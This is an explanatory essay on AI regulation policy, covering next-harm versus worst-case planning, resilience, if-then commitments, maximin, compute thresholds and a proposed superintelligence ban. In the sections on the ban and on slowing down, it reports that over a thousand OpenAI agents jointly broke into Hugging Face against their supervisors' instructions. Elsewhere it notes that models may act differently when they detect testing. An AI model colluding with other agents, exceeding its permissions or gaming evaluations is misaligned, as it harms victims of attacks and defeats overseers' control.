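Kasirzadeh argues that societies may never agree on the odds of extinction, but they can agree that financial models should resist manipulation and that self-driving cars should keep to the speed limit. Legislators can write laws against such failures without judging scenarios about superintelligence. Most researchers already work on concrete problems of this kind. Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with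 extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete remedy.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position through the theory of probability. A car insurer can estimate risk from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of past cases nor a precise model, so their estimates are personal judgments and often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that people with very different values can accept, and that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

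Their point about probability can also be used against them, because a risk isn't small just because nobody can estimate it. They also admit that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost to restriction. Their argument supports looking for measures that don't depend on estimating the risk.

Some legal scholars look for agreement in the interests that the law already protects. *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, an October 2026 article in Homeland Security News Wire, names four: privacy, autonomy, equality and safety. A harm-centred law would attach duties to those interests whatever the technology, whereas the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 covers only intimate images published without consent. *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (Lu, 2024) adds a duty to disclose harms, because people can't use their rights against damage they can't see.

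Broad duties are attractive because they are durable. A duty to protect safety could apply to a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm and to an agent that breaks into a hospital, without a new bill for each. But "protect autonomy" is too broad to give an engineer much to test, and a list of four interests doesn't help a legislature decide which threat to address first.

Brundage thinks the order of priorities matters most. He describes AI policy as being in "triage mode" after a wasted 2025, and hopes at best to "80/20" it, which means removing 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that an earlier start would have allowed. (The figures are a rule of thumb.) His first priority is preventing the worst outcomes, such as an AI-enabled pathogen that kills billions, a takeover by rogue AI or a permanent global dictatorship. He expects governments to fail on some of the next tier down,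 which includes terrorist attacks that "only" kill thousands or millions. Attacks on that scale would far exceed the state frontier laws' threshold for a catastrophe.

That is close to the reverse of a next-harm policy, and it shows a gap in the premise about agreement. People with opposite views on extinction can support the same bill, but they will still disagree about which bill to prioritize in the last week of the session. Brundage, for example, dismisses many state AI laws as counterproductive or aimed at less urgent risks. The camps disagree less about the measures themselves. Brundage wants stronger versions of the California and New York laws and outside audits of the most capable companies, and a legislator worried only about next year's cyberattacks could vote for both.

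### Can legislators tighten the rules later?

Kasirzadeh draws on the history of engineering. Inspections of early aircraft grew into today's airworthiness rules as regulators learned from failures, and Kasirzadeh expects AI standards to develop in the same way. The obvious worry is that this took decades in aviation, and AI is improving much faster than aircraft did, doubling in ability every few months.

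The industry can also resist regulation. According to Brundage, lobbying weakened both the California and New York laws, and political funds set up to stop AI regulation grew in 2025. California's law requires a company to publish a safety policy, but Brundage complains that the policy can be "garbage". A weak rule may even make a stronger one harder to pass, since opponents can point out that a law already exists. Badly drawn categories are also not always easy to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a law that labels a whole field such as insurance "high-risk" may treat a program that reads scanned forms like one that decides claims.

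There is some hopeful evidence from Illinois, which added its audit requirement only ten months after California's law, fast by the standards of aviation. But Illinois was a different legislature writing a new law, so this shows that states copy and extend one another's laws, not that a state will strengthen its own.

*Radical Optionality* proposes building government capacity now so that officials can respond to many possible futures. It assumes a real possibility that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years, and profound uncertainty about what such systems will do. If that is right, governments have a good reason to hire experts before writing detailed rules. This assumption is more modest than a forecast of extinction, but it still concerns very advanced AI. The next-harm argument therefore can't entirely avoid discussing very advanced AI if it relies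 on regulators being ready for what comes after.

A legislature can also agree on the tightening in advance. An *if-then commitment*, an idea that the AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky helped popularise, requires a developer to put certain safeguards in place before going further if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. People who disagree about when the ability will appear can sign the same commitment, because it requires the safeguards only once tests find the ability.

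Companies have already acted on this kind of reasoning. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks that year for managing the risks of more capable models. The frameworks differ over which risks they cover, what triggers they set and what happens when a model reaches one, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Tests determine whether a model has reached a trigger, which is a problem if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. An if-then rule in a statute would at least stop a company from changing its own trigger.

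### What broad precaution costs

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor took on the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable abilities justify "extraordinary" regulation, including bans on selling products that the government thinks too dangerous. Their reply is the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, and it gives the word three marks. An intervention is more extraordinary if it

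- restricts people because of harms that someone anticipates, when nobody has yet suffered or demonstrated them;
- puts the burden on people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse;
- bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration.

These marks are matters of degree, and an intervention with more of them needs a better justification. A presidential order forbidding the release of a model because of what criminals might do with it could have all three. The same ban in a statute would lack the third, and a programme to repair hospitals' computer systems has none.

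They begin their account of the drawbacks with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of those weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such physical constraint. The techniques are widely known, and rivals can catch up within months. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to control open-weight models and then perhaps research itself.

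They also recall earlier panics. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised any online description of how to make a bomb. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government treated encryption software as a weapon under export rules and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

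Two episodes chosen for their bad outcomes can't establish that precaution usually fails, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that Americans accepted wider surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. Most of the drawbacks they describe also come from *nonproliferation*, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands. They place voluntary testing before release low on the scale and think it could give defenders more time. The premise that precaution has serious drawbacks therefore holds for licensing or bans, but it is a much weaker argument against a duty to test.

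### Resilience as the alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor would spend the effort on *resilience*, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. It involves acting before a harm occurs so as to limit the damage when it does. In their 2025 essay they sort the policies into four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Protecting society's foundations | a free press, fair labour markets |
| Building capacity to respond | research funding, transparency, technical experts in government |
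| Defences useful whatever AI becomes | early warning, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
| Spreading AI widely | open models, competition, several regulators instead of one |

They describe all their proposals except making AI widely available as "no regret", because those proposals would help whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or something far stranger. Wide availability would help defenders if AI is ordinary, but it might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still cautiously favour it, and would change course if the evidence changed. A legislator deciding whether to support wide availability therefore has to take a view about very advanced AI.

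For biological attacks, resilience means obstructing the steps an attacker must take after getting help from a chatbot. Firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. These measures work just as well against a terrorist who learned from a textbook.

On cyberattacks, Narayanan and Kapoor point to automated tools that look for software flaws. These tools have been "superhuman" for years, anyone can download them, and defenders have gained most because they know their own systems and can test them freely. The comparison is weaker now because a person needs skill to exploit the flaws the older tools find, while the OpenAI models that solved the UK's hardest cyber range in December went from finding weaknesses to controlling the network unaided. Defenders can use the same models, but a small hospital may take months to fix a flaw that a model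 finds quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

They acknowledge that governments neglect this work because resilience needs money from legislatures and cooperation among many agencies, while a restriction on AI companies may need only the president's signature. They think veto points accumulated over decades have made the US federal government bad at the first kind of job. They could find no concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, which people on both sides support. They also stress, correctly, that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but taxpayers and hospitals pay instead. The case for resilience over restriction therefore depends on governments soon getting better at something they currently do badly.

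### Racing the adaptation buffer

How soon rules are needed depends on how long a dangerous ability stays scarce. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time to prepare between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, so the buffer for cyberattacks is roughly that long.

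Some laws take effect within a buffer of this length, and others take longer. Newsom signed California's frontier law at the end of September 2025, and it took effect about three months later, on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed that state's law in December 2025, and its effective date is 1 January 2027, just over twelve months later. Accounts of the Illinois law differ on when its duties begin. Its governor signed it in July 2026, so a buffer that opened that month would close in January or February 2027, and any duty starting later would miss it.

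GPT-6 Astra existed by September 2026, when an outside firm was testing it, but the UK institute did not report its success against the hardened range until 1 December. If Epoch AI's lag holds for the ability to break into a hardened network, open-weight models will have that ability by March or April 2027. Suppose, generously, that a legislature had a bill ready and the governor signed it on the day of the announcement.

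| | At California's pace | At New York's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| In force | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| Open-weight models catch up | March or April 2027 | March or April 2027 |
| Result | on time, with a month to spare at most | eight or nine months late |

No legislature is that quick. Both states took about nine months from introducing a bill to signing it. If drafting began on 1 December, even the faster state's rule would come about a year later, long after the buffer had ended.

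Models keep improving while a rule is drafted and brought into force. The UK institute estimated in February that the length of cyber task models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 6 in twelve months and about 22 in 21 months, the time New York took, including drafting. A rule based on what models could do when drafting began would be badly out of date when it took effect. Newer models have already beaten that trend, so these factors may be too low.

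Some of this delay is a choice, because legislatures can make a law effective at once but often pick a later date to give companies time to comply. The lag might also lengthen if the makers of open-weight models released them more cautiously. Neither an earlier effective date nor a longer lag would help much if drafting still took nine months.

Delay harms some kinds of rules more than others. A rule that keeps a particular ability behind a company's safeguards does little once anyone can download a model that has it. A reporting duty that starts late misses earlier incidents but still catches later ones. Money for hospitals' defences is useful whenever it arrives, though patients bear the risk until then. To restrict access in time, legislators would have to write the rule before models have the ability, which is more precaution than many supporters of the next-harm argument are comfortable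 with. An if-then statute makes this easier to accept, because it restricts nothing until a test shows the ability. The legislature has already acted by then, so the remaining delay is in testing. For GPT-6 Astra, testing alone took two or three months of a buffer of six or seven.

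## The argument for planning for the worst case

The case for writing rules for the next harms depends on legislators being able to correct their mistakes later, but a large enough catastrophe could leave nobody able to correct them. Supporters of worst-case planning therefore want legislators to start with the most severe outcomes, even if those outcomes seem unlikely.

In 2024 the legal scholar Noam Kolt gave the name "algorithmic black swans" to AI harms that would be enormous and hard to foresee. A black swan is an extreme event that few people expect but that seems explainable afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Kolt's examples include farming software that causes widespread crop failures, and a system that saves energy at water treatment plants by cutting off their power. Kolt argues that companies have little incentive to prevent such harms because society would suffer most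 of the damage.

Regulators can't write rules for dangers that nobody has foreseen, so Kolt proposes that they use a portfolio of unrelated strategies that can grow with the problem. They would also keep trying new strategies and give extra weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. The extra weight is the controversial part, because a large enough weight could justify almost any restriction.

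### How small a risk deserves attention

Huw Price, one of the two critics of *Nature*'s editorial, suggests the title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) as a slogan for their principle that bigger dangers deserve attention at lower odds. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. Price thinks AI should be much safer than either. As a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk to humanity, he suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

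The comparison is very crude, since AI has no natural unit equivalent to a flight. A chance of 1 in 10 million per model would mean something different from the same chance per century. But the figure doesn't affect Price's main point that people who want to set extinction aside carry the burden of proof, as the prosecution does in a criminal court.

A familiar objection is *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger talks a man out of his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the loss. If tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand anything by naming a big enough disaster. Price accepts the objection in general but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because experts give odds that are far from tiny. This reply depends on the experts' estimates being sound. Even if they are right, a legislature still has to weigh the danger against the cost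 of preventing it.

### Expected value and unknown odds

The standard way to make that comparison is to calculate *expected value* by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A 1% chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million, so a measure that removes the risk is worth up to $10 million.

The method needs probabilities, and sometimes there aren't any worth using. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, means that people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2024) describes an urn of 250 balls, some blue and some green, in unknown proportions. A player wins $1,000 for drawing blue and pays $1,000 for drawing green, but has no way to know the odds. Sunstein asks whether the chance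 that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no good basis for an answer.

Officials can sometimes decide with only partial knowledge. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Sunstein calls this *bounded uncertainty*. Knowing the range doesn't help with a technology whose possible harms run from nothing to human extinction and whose possible benefits run from nothing to trillions of dollars. Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't help either, since officials have no more reason to believe that than any other set of probabilities.

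Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman argued that people behave as if they had assigned a probability to every event. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, applies this argument to government. Commuters may say they can't estimate the chance of an attack on the New York subway, but they still go to work, so they must think the chance is negligible. Officials also have to make choices, and Phillips-Robins concludes that US agencies should quantify catastrophic risks and weigh costs against benefits as usual.

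Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about traffic and strangers, but nobody would base policy on those probabilities. That seems right. A decision to permit or ban a technology implies a view of the odds, but the implied probability isn't evidence of the actual odds.

### When maximin makes sense

A planner who doesn't know the probabilities of different outcomes can use *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B because a slap is better than being shot. If the chooser knew that A had a 99.99999% chance of winning $100 and that B almost always ended in a slap, A might be the better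 choice.

The political philosopher John Rawls thought that maximin was a rule of thumb for unusual situations. It works best when three things are true together:

- the chooser can't estimate the probabilities;
- the chooser cares little for any gain beyond what the safe option guarantees;
- the other options could end in ways that are very hard to accept.

Gardiner used these conditions to defend precaution on climate change and genetically modified crops, and added that a threat has to be realistic. This brings maximin a little closer to the next-harm approach, which also requires a threat to be credible. But a threat can be realistic without a worked-out pathway or a demonstrated capability, so Gardiner's version would cover dangers that a next-harm policy leaves out.

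Rawls's second condition is that people care little about what they would give up. AI fits it badly, because few people feel that way. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. If precaution meant giving up almost nothing, everyone would take it without needing a rule.

In an earlier article, Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, judged the rule generally bad for regulation, because it would probably make people worse off. He found it attractive under four conditions:

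1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
2. The worst cases are highly improbable but so bad that their expected cost is still large.
3. Officials face Knightian uncertainty.
4. The odds have a "fat tail", which means that extreme outcomes are more likely than they would usually be.

Under all of these except Knightian uncertainty, where the odds are unknown, a careful expected-value calculation would often recommend the same precautions as maximin. Maximin therefore makes the most difference when the odds are unknown, but Sunstein raises three problems with using it even then.

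Eliminating the worst case can be expensive and create new risks. Suppose a society faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 lesser dangers, some of them 90% likely. If it spends heavily to eliminate each catastrophe, it may have nothing left to address the likely dangers.

Precaution can also prevent what Sunstein calls "miracles", extremely good outcomes whose probability is low or unknown. A rule based only on the worst case doesn't account for them. In AI, the miracle might be a cure for most major diseases. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI could achieve that in five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

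Finally, a precaution can create new dangers of unknown probability. For example, a country that stops its most careful developers might leave AI development to reckless ones. Stopping the careful developers and letting them continue could then both lead to catastrophe, and maximin would give no clear answer unless officials could tell which catastrophe was worse.

However, Sunstein thinks maximin is most sensible when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and the safer option gives up little. He also thinks officials can often judge what is at stake on each side even when they can't judge the odds. If the danger is catastrophic and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, including for AI, even if that means taking too many precautions.

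### Paying to keep an option open

Sunstein had already proposed two narrower forms of precaution in a 2006 article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. His Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special measures against the worst outcomes, partly because people tend to underrate rare disasters. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, officials who know little about how likely or serious an irreversible harm is should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later.

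Catastrophic harms can be reversible. A $1 billion cyberattack counts as a catastrophe under state frontier laws, but the victims may be able to restore everything they lost. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, even if it turns out to be harmless.

In economics, *option value* is the value of being able to decide later. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a model has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 20 units and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100. Publishing it today has an expected value of 18 − 10 = 8. If six months of tests would reveal for certain whether the model is harmful, the developer could wait and publish it only if it is harmless. That raises the expected value to 18, so waiting is worth up to 10 units more than publishing today.

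Delay has option value only if people learn something from it. If the tests can't distinguish a harmful model from a harmless one, the delay has only downsides. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, for instance if patients die while a useful medical model is still being tested. Opponents of regulation can use the same reasoning to postpone a rule until they know more. Whether option value favours delaying the technology or the rule depends on which would be harder to reverse.

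### Three policies compared

An example with illustrative numbers shows where the next-harm approach fits. An AI catastrophe would cause society a loss of 1,000 units, and without further precautions its probability is *p*. The legislature can choose among three policies.

| Policy | Cost of the policy | Catastrophic risk removed | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | none | 1 + 1,000*p* |
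| Next-harm | 3 | half | 3 + 500*p* |
| Strict | 10 | all | 10 |

The next-harm policy is better than the light one when 3 + 500*p* is less than 1 + 1,000*p*, which means *p* is above 0.4%. It is better than the strict one when 3 + 500*p* is less than 10, which means *p* is below 1.4%. The legislature should therefore choose the light policy if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.4% and the strict one if it is above 1.4%.

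These limits hold only if measures against near-term harms also remove half of the catastrophic risk. If the share they remove, the *overlap*, is *f*, the next-harm policy costs 3 + 1,000(1 − *f*)*p*. It beats the light policy when *p* is above 0.002/*f*, and the strict one when *p* is below 0.007/(1 − *f*). Some value of *p* meets both conditions only if 0.002/*f* is less than 0.007/(1 − *f*), which simplifies to *f* > 2/9, or about 22%.

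| Overlap (*f*) | The next-harm policy is best when *p* is |
|---|---|
| 10% | never |
| 30% | between 0.67% and 1% |
| 50% | between 0.4% and 1.4% |
| 80% | between 0.25% and 3.5% |
| 100% | above 0.2% |

The case for the next-harm approach therefore depends on the overlap. If the overlap is large, the approach is best across a wide range of odds of catastrophe, so people who disagree about those odds can support it. If the overlap is small, the approach is never best in this example, however well it deals with fraud or hacked hospitals.

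The example understates the value of the next-harm policy because it ignores the benefit of preventing the near-term harms themselves. If that benefit were worth 1 unit, the policy's net cost would fall to 2 and the required overlap to 1/9, or about 11%. The cost of the strict policy matters even more, and someone who expects AI to cure diseases would include the lost cures in it. If the strict policy cost 100 units instead of 10, the next-harm policy with an overlap of half would be best for any *p* from 0.4% to 19.4%, and an overlap of just over 2% would make it best for some *p*.

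Officials won't know *p*, but they may be able to set bounds on it. If they know only that it is between 0 and 2%, the light policy could turn out up to 11 units worse than the best choice, and the strict policy up to 9 units worse. The next-harm policy, again with an overlap of half, would be at most 3 units worse, which makes it a good hedge under moderate uncertainty. If officials can't rule out a *p* above 3.2%, the strict policy becomes the safer hedge.

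A maximin planner looks only at each policy's worst outcome, so would ignore all these calculations. If the catastrophe happens, the total cost is 1,001 units under the light policy and 1,003 under the next-harm one, while the strict policy costs 10 whatever happens. The planner would choose the strict policy even if *p* were one in a billion. The planner would also rank the next-harm policy last and give the overlap no value, because halving the probability of the catastrophe doesn't make it any smaller.

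Price's aviation standard gives a different result. At odds of 1 in 10 million, a catastrophe that costs 1,000 units adds only 0.0001 to the expected cost, so the light policy is easily the best. The strict policy would be better only if the catastrophe cost more than 90 million units. Some people would put the cost of extinction at least that high, so disagreement about the value of humanity's future can matter as much as disagreement about the odds.

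### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, partly in response to that summer's escapes. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

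The Act would permanently ban *artificial superintelligence*, meaning AI more capable than people. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

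The sponsors have described the ban's scope in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, applies the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, applies it to systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both also include any system capable of disempowering humanity. The difference matters because a model can match people at many tasks long before it surpasses them in most domains.

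The Act also bans the steps towards superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them.

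The two main parts of the Act need different justifications. The pause fits the option-value argument, since officials could learn something during it and it would end once rules were in place. The permanent ban is closer to maximin. It would remove both the worst case and the possible miracles, and the argument for it doesn't depend on estimating how likely either is.

Reason objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weak on its own, because a law that applies only after irreversible harm comes too late. The breadth of the precursor clause is a more serious problem. The phrase "could lead to" sets no minimum probability, and the sponsors say that current models can automate research and hack into computers, so by their own account the Act would outlaw systems that people already use. This makes the strict policy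 in the three-policy example much more burdensome.

The hacking trait also poses one of the next credible harms, so a legislator with no view on superintelligence might want to restrict it anyway. The best way might be a separate rule about safeguards or access, which wouldn't need to ban possession of the model.

The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. By November Casar was discussing a "skinny bill" aimed only at *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thought it might attract Republican votes. The evaluation group METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed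 most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

### Calls to slow down

In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate to halt the construction of data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the announcement from his office, noted that some industry leaders were open to slowing down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, and Amodei had said much the same, so neither was committed to going first.

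In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face intrusion had shown a large group of agents working together on attacks nobody had asked for. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

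Despite its scale, much of this prediction resembles a next credible harm. It takes a real incident, extends it by one step and gives a date. Someone who rejects every argument about extinction could still take it seriously, though the step from one company's poorly contained test to the whole internet is a big one.

Amodei proposed three measures:

- independent evaluators with the access of an employee, working inside each leading company;
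- common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries;
- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk supported the idea but expected research to continue regardless, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against misuse by customers, but it wouldn't address AI that speeds up its own development inside a company.

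Governments were less receptive. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". China's suspicion is understandable, since Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead.

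The best part of Amodei's argument is about how to use the time gained by slowing AI development. He thinks the pause that many researchers called for in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger. This is an option-value argument, and it succeeds only if the research makes progress during the slowdown. Amodei gives good reasons to expect progress, but no measure that outsiders could use to judge whether the time had been well spent.

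In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed with principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes careful companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei gives no argument for this optimism. The missing argument matters because someone who expects even careful companies to fail would find Sanders's ban more logical than a speed limit.

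### False precision and apparent neutrality

The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch objects to the reasoning behind many of these proposals. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), accepts that long-term risks are real and that future people matter, but criticises the mathematics some people use to rank those risks above everything else.

One criticism of this argument is that it is falsely precise. If an analyst counts a practically infinite number of future people, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive now. The 1% is usually an expert's personal judgment, but in a formula it looks like a measurement.

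Price and Phillips-Robins had answered similar objections before the paper appeared. Price argues that rough and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management, and that people have to use them whenever doing nothing is also a choice. Phillips-Robins shares some of the worry about calculations that depend on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, and would require agencies to publish written reasons alongside the numbers. The objection is also much weaker when the stakes are finite. A 1% chance of a cyberattack that does $100 billion in damage is an expected loss of $1 billion, even if future generations aren't counted.

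AlgorithmWatch also argues that the method only appears neutral. A policy that focuses on extinction seems to take no political side because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. But formulas handle deaths and dollars more easily than dignity or justice, so values that are hard to count get left out. The comparison of three policies has the same defect, because it treats the strict policy's 10 units as a single total, whether they come from the shareholders of AI companies or from patients waiting for a drug.

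However precise expected-value totals are, a legislature can set limits that they may not override. Sunstein cites experiments in which people had to choose a principle for distributing goods. Most wanted the highest average, provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum. Policymakers could treat basic rights as a similar floor in AI policy and use expected value to choose among the options that respect it.

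Loi and colleagues also argue that formal methods favour dangers with short, easily modelled chains of causes, though they concede that this suspected bias needs empirical research. They describe a slower route to disaster, in which violations of human rights weaken democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and societies can't respond when an existential threat arrives. If this route is real, protecting people's rights today would also remove some catastrophic risk, and the overlap between the two aims would be larger than a planner would find by looking only at hacking and weapons.

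## Which models and companies a law covers: compute and revenue thresholds

Whether a law targets the next harm or the worst one, it needs a *coverage threshold*, the line that decides which models or companies it applies to. Frontier AI laws set this threshold mainly by training compute, and the American state laws also use a company's revenue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure. A model's danger deserves scrutiny but is hard to measure, while anyone with a few facts about the model can estimate its training compute.

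### Counting the operations

The usual estimate needs only two facts about a model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token in training. It uses about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

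Take a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is well above the EU threshold of 10^25 but only about a third of the American threshold of 10^26. The developer would cross the American threshold by training the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

Regulators can check the estimate against the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Training the hypothetical model would therefore take 16,000 of these chips about twelve weeks, and longer in practice, because chips don't always run at full speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that companies report both estimates,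 since a large gap between them could reveal a mistake or a false declaration.

There is less agreement about which compute to count. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers train a model further so that it follows instructions or reasons better. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the later stages usually added about 1%. A recital in the EU's AI Act also counts the later stages and the compute used to generate artificial training data. The choice matters more now that some developers use much more compute for later training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on these later stages. At that share, a model with 9 × 10^24 operations of pre-training would be below the EU threshold by Heim and Koessler's method and above it by the Act's.

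### Where the numbers came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024). Companies had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. No model on the market had reached 10^26, so the order was aimed at future models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later xAI released Grok 3, the first model to pass 10^26.

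The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and several models had probably crossed it by the time the AI Act became law in 2024. The Act puts extra duties on models that pose "systemic risk", which mostly means models as capable as the most advanced ones. Article 51 presumes that a model above the threshold is that capable. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can try to show that its model poses no such risk. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the official guidelines, notes that the burden of proof is on the provider and that the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because it has many users.

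The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) rightly objects in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that neither the EU nor the US justified its compute threshold. The EU's threshold was roughly the compute used to train the frontier models of 2023, and the American one was just above that. Neither was based on evidence that models become dangerous at that point.

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, originally set its threshold only by training compute, at 10^26 operations. Its final version also required that compute to cost more than $100 million. In his veto, Governor Newsom questioned whether a law should rely on cost and computation rather than a system's actual risks. SB 53 still uses the 10^26 threshold, but reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

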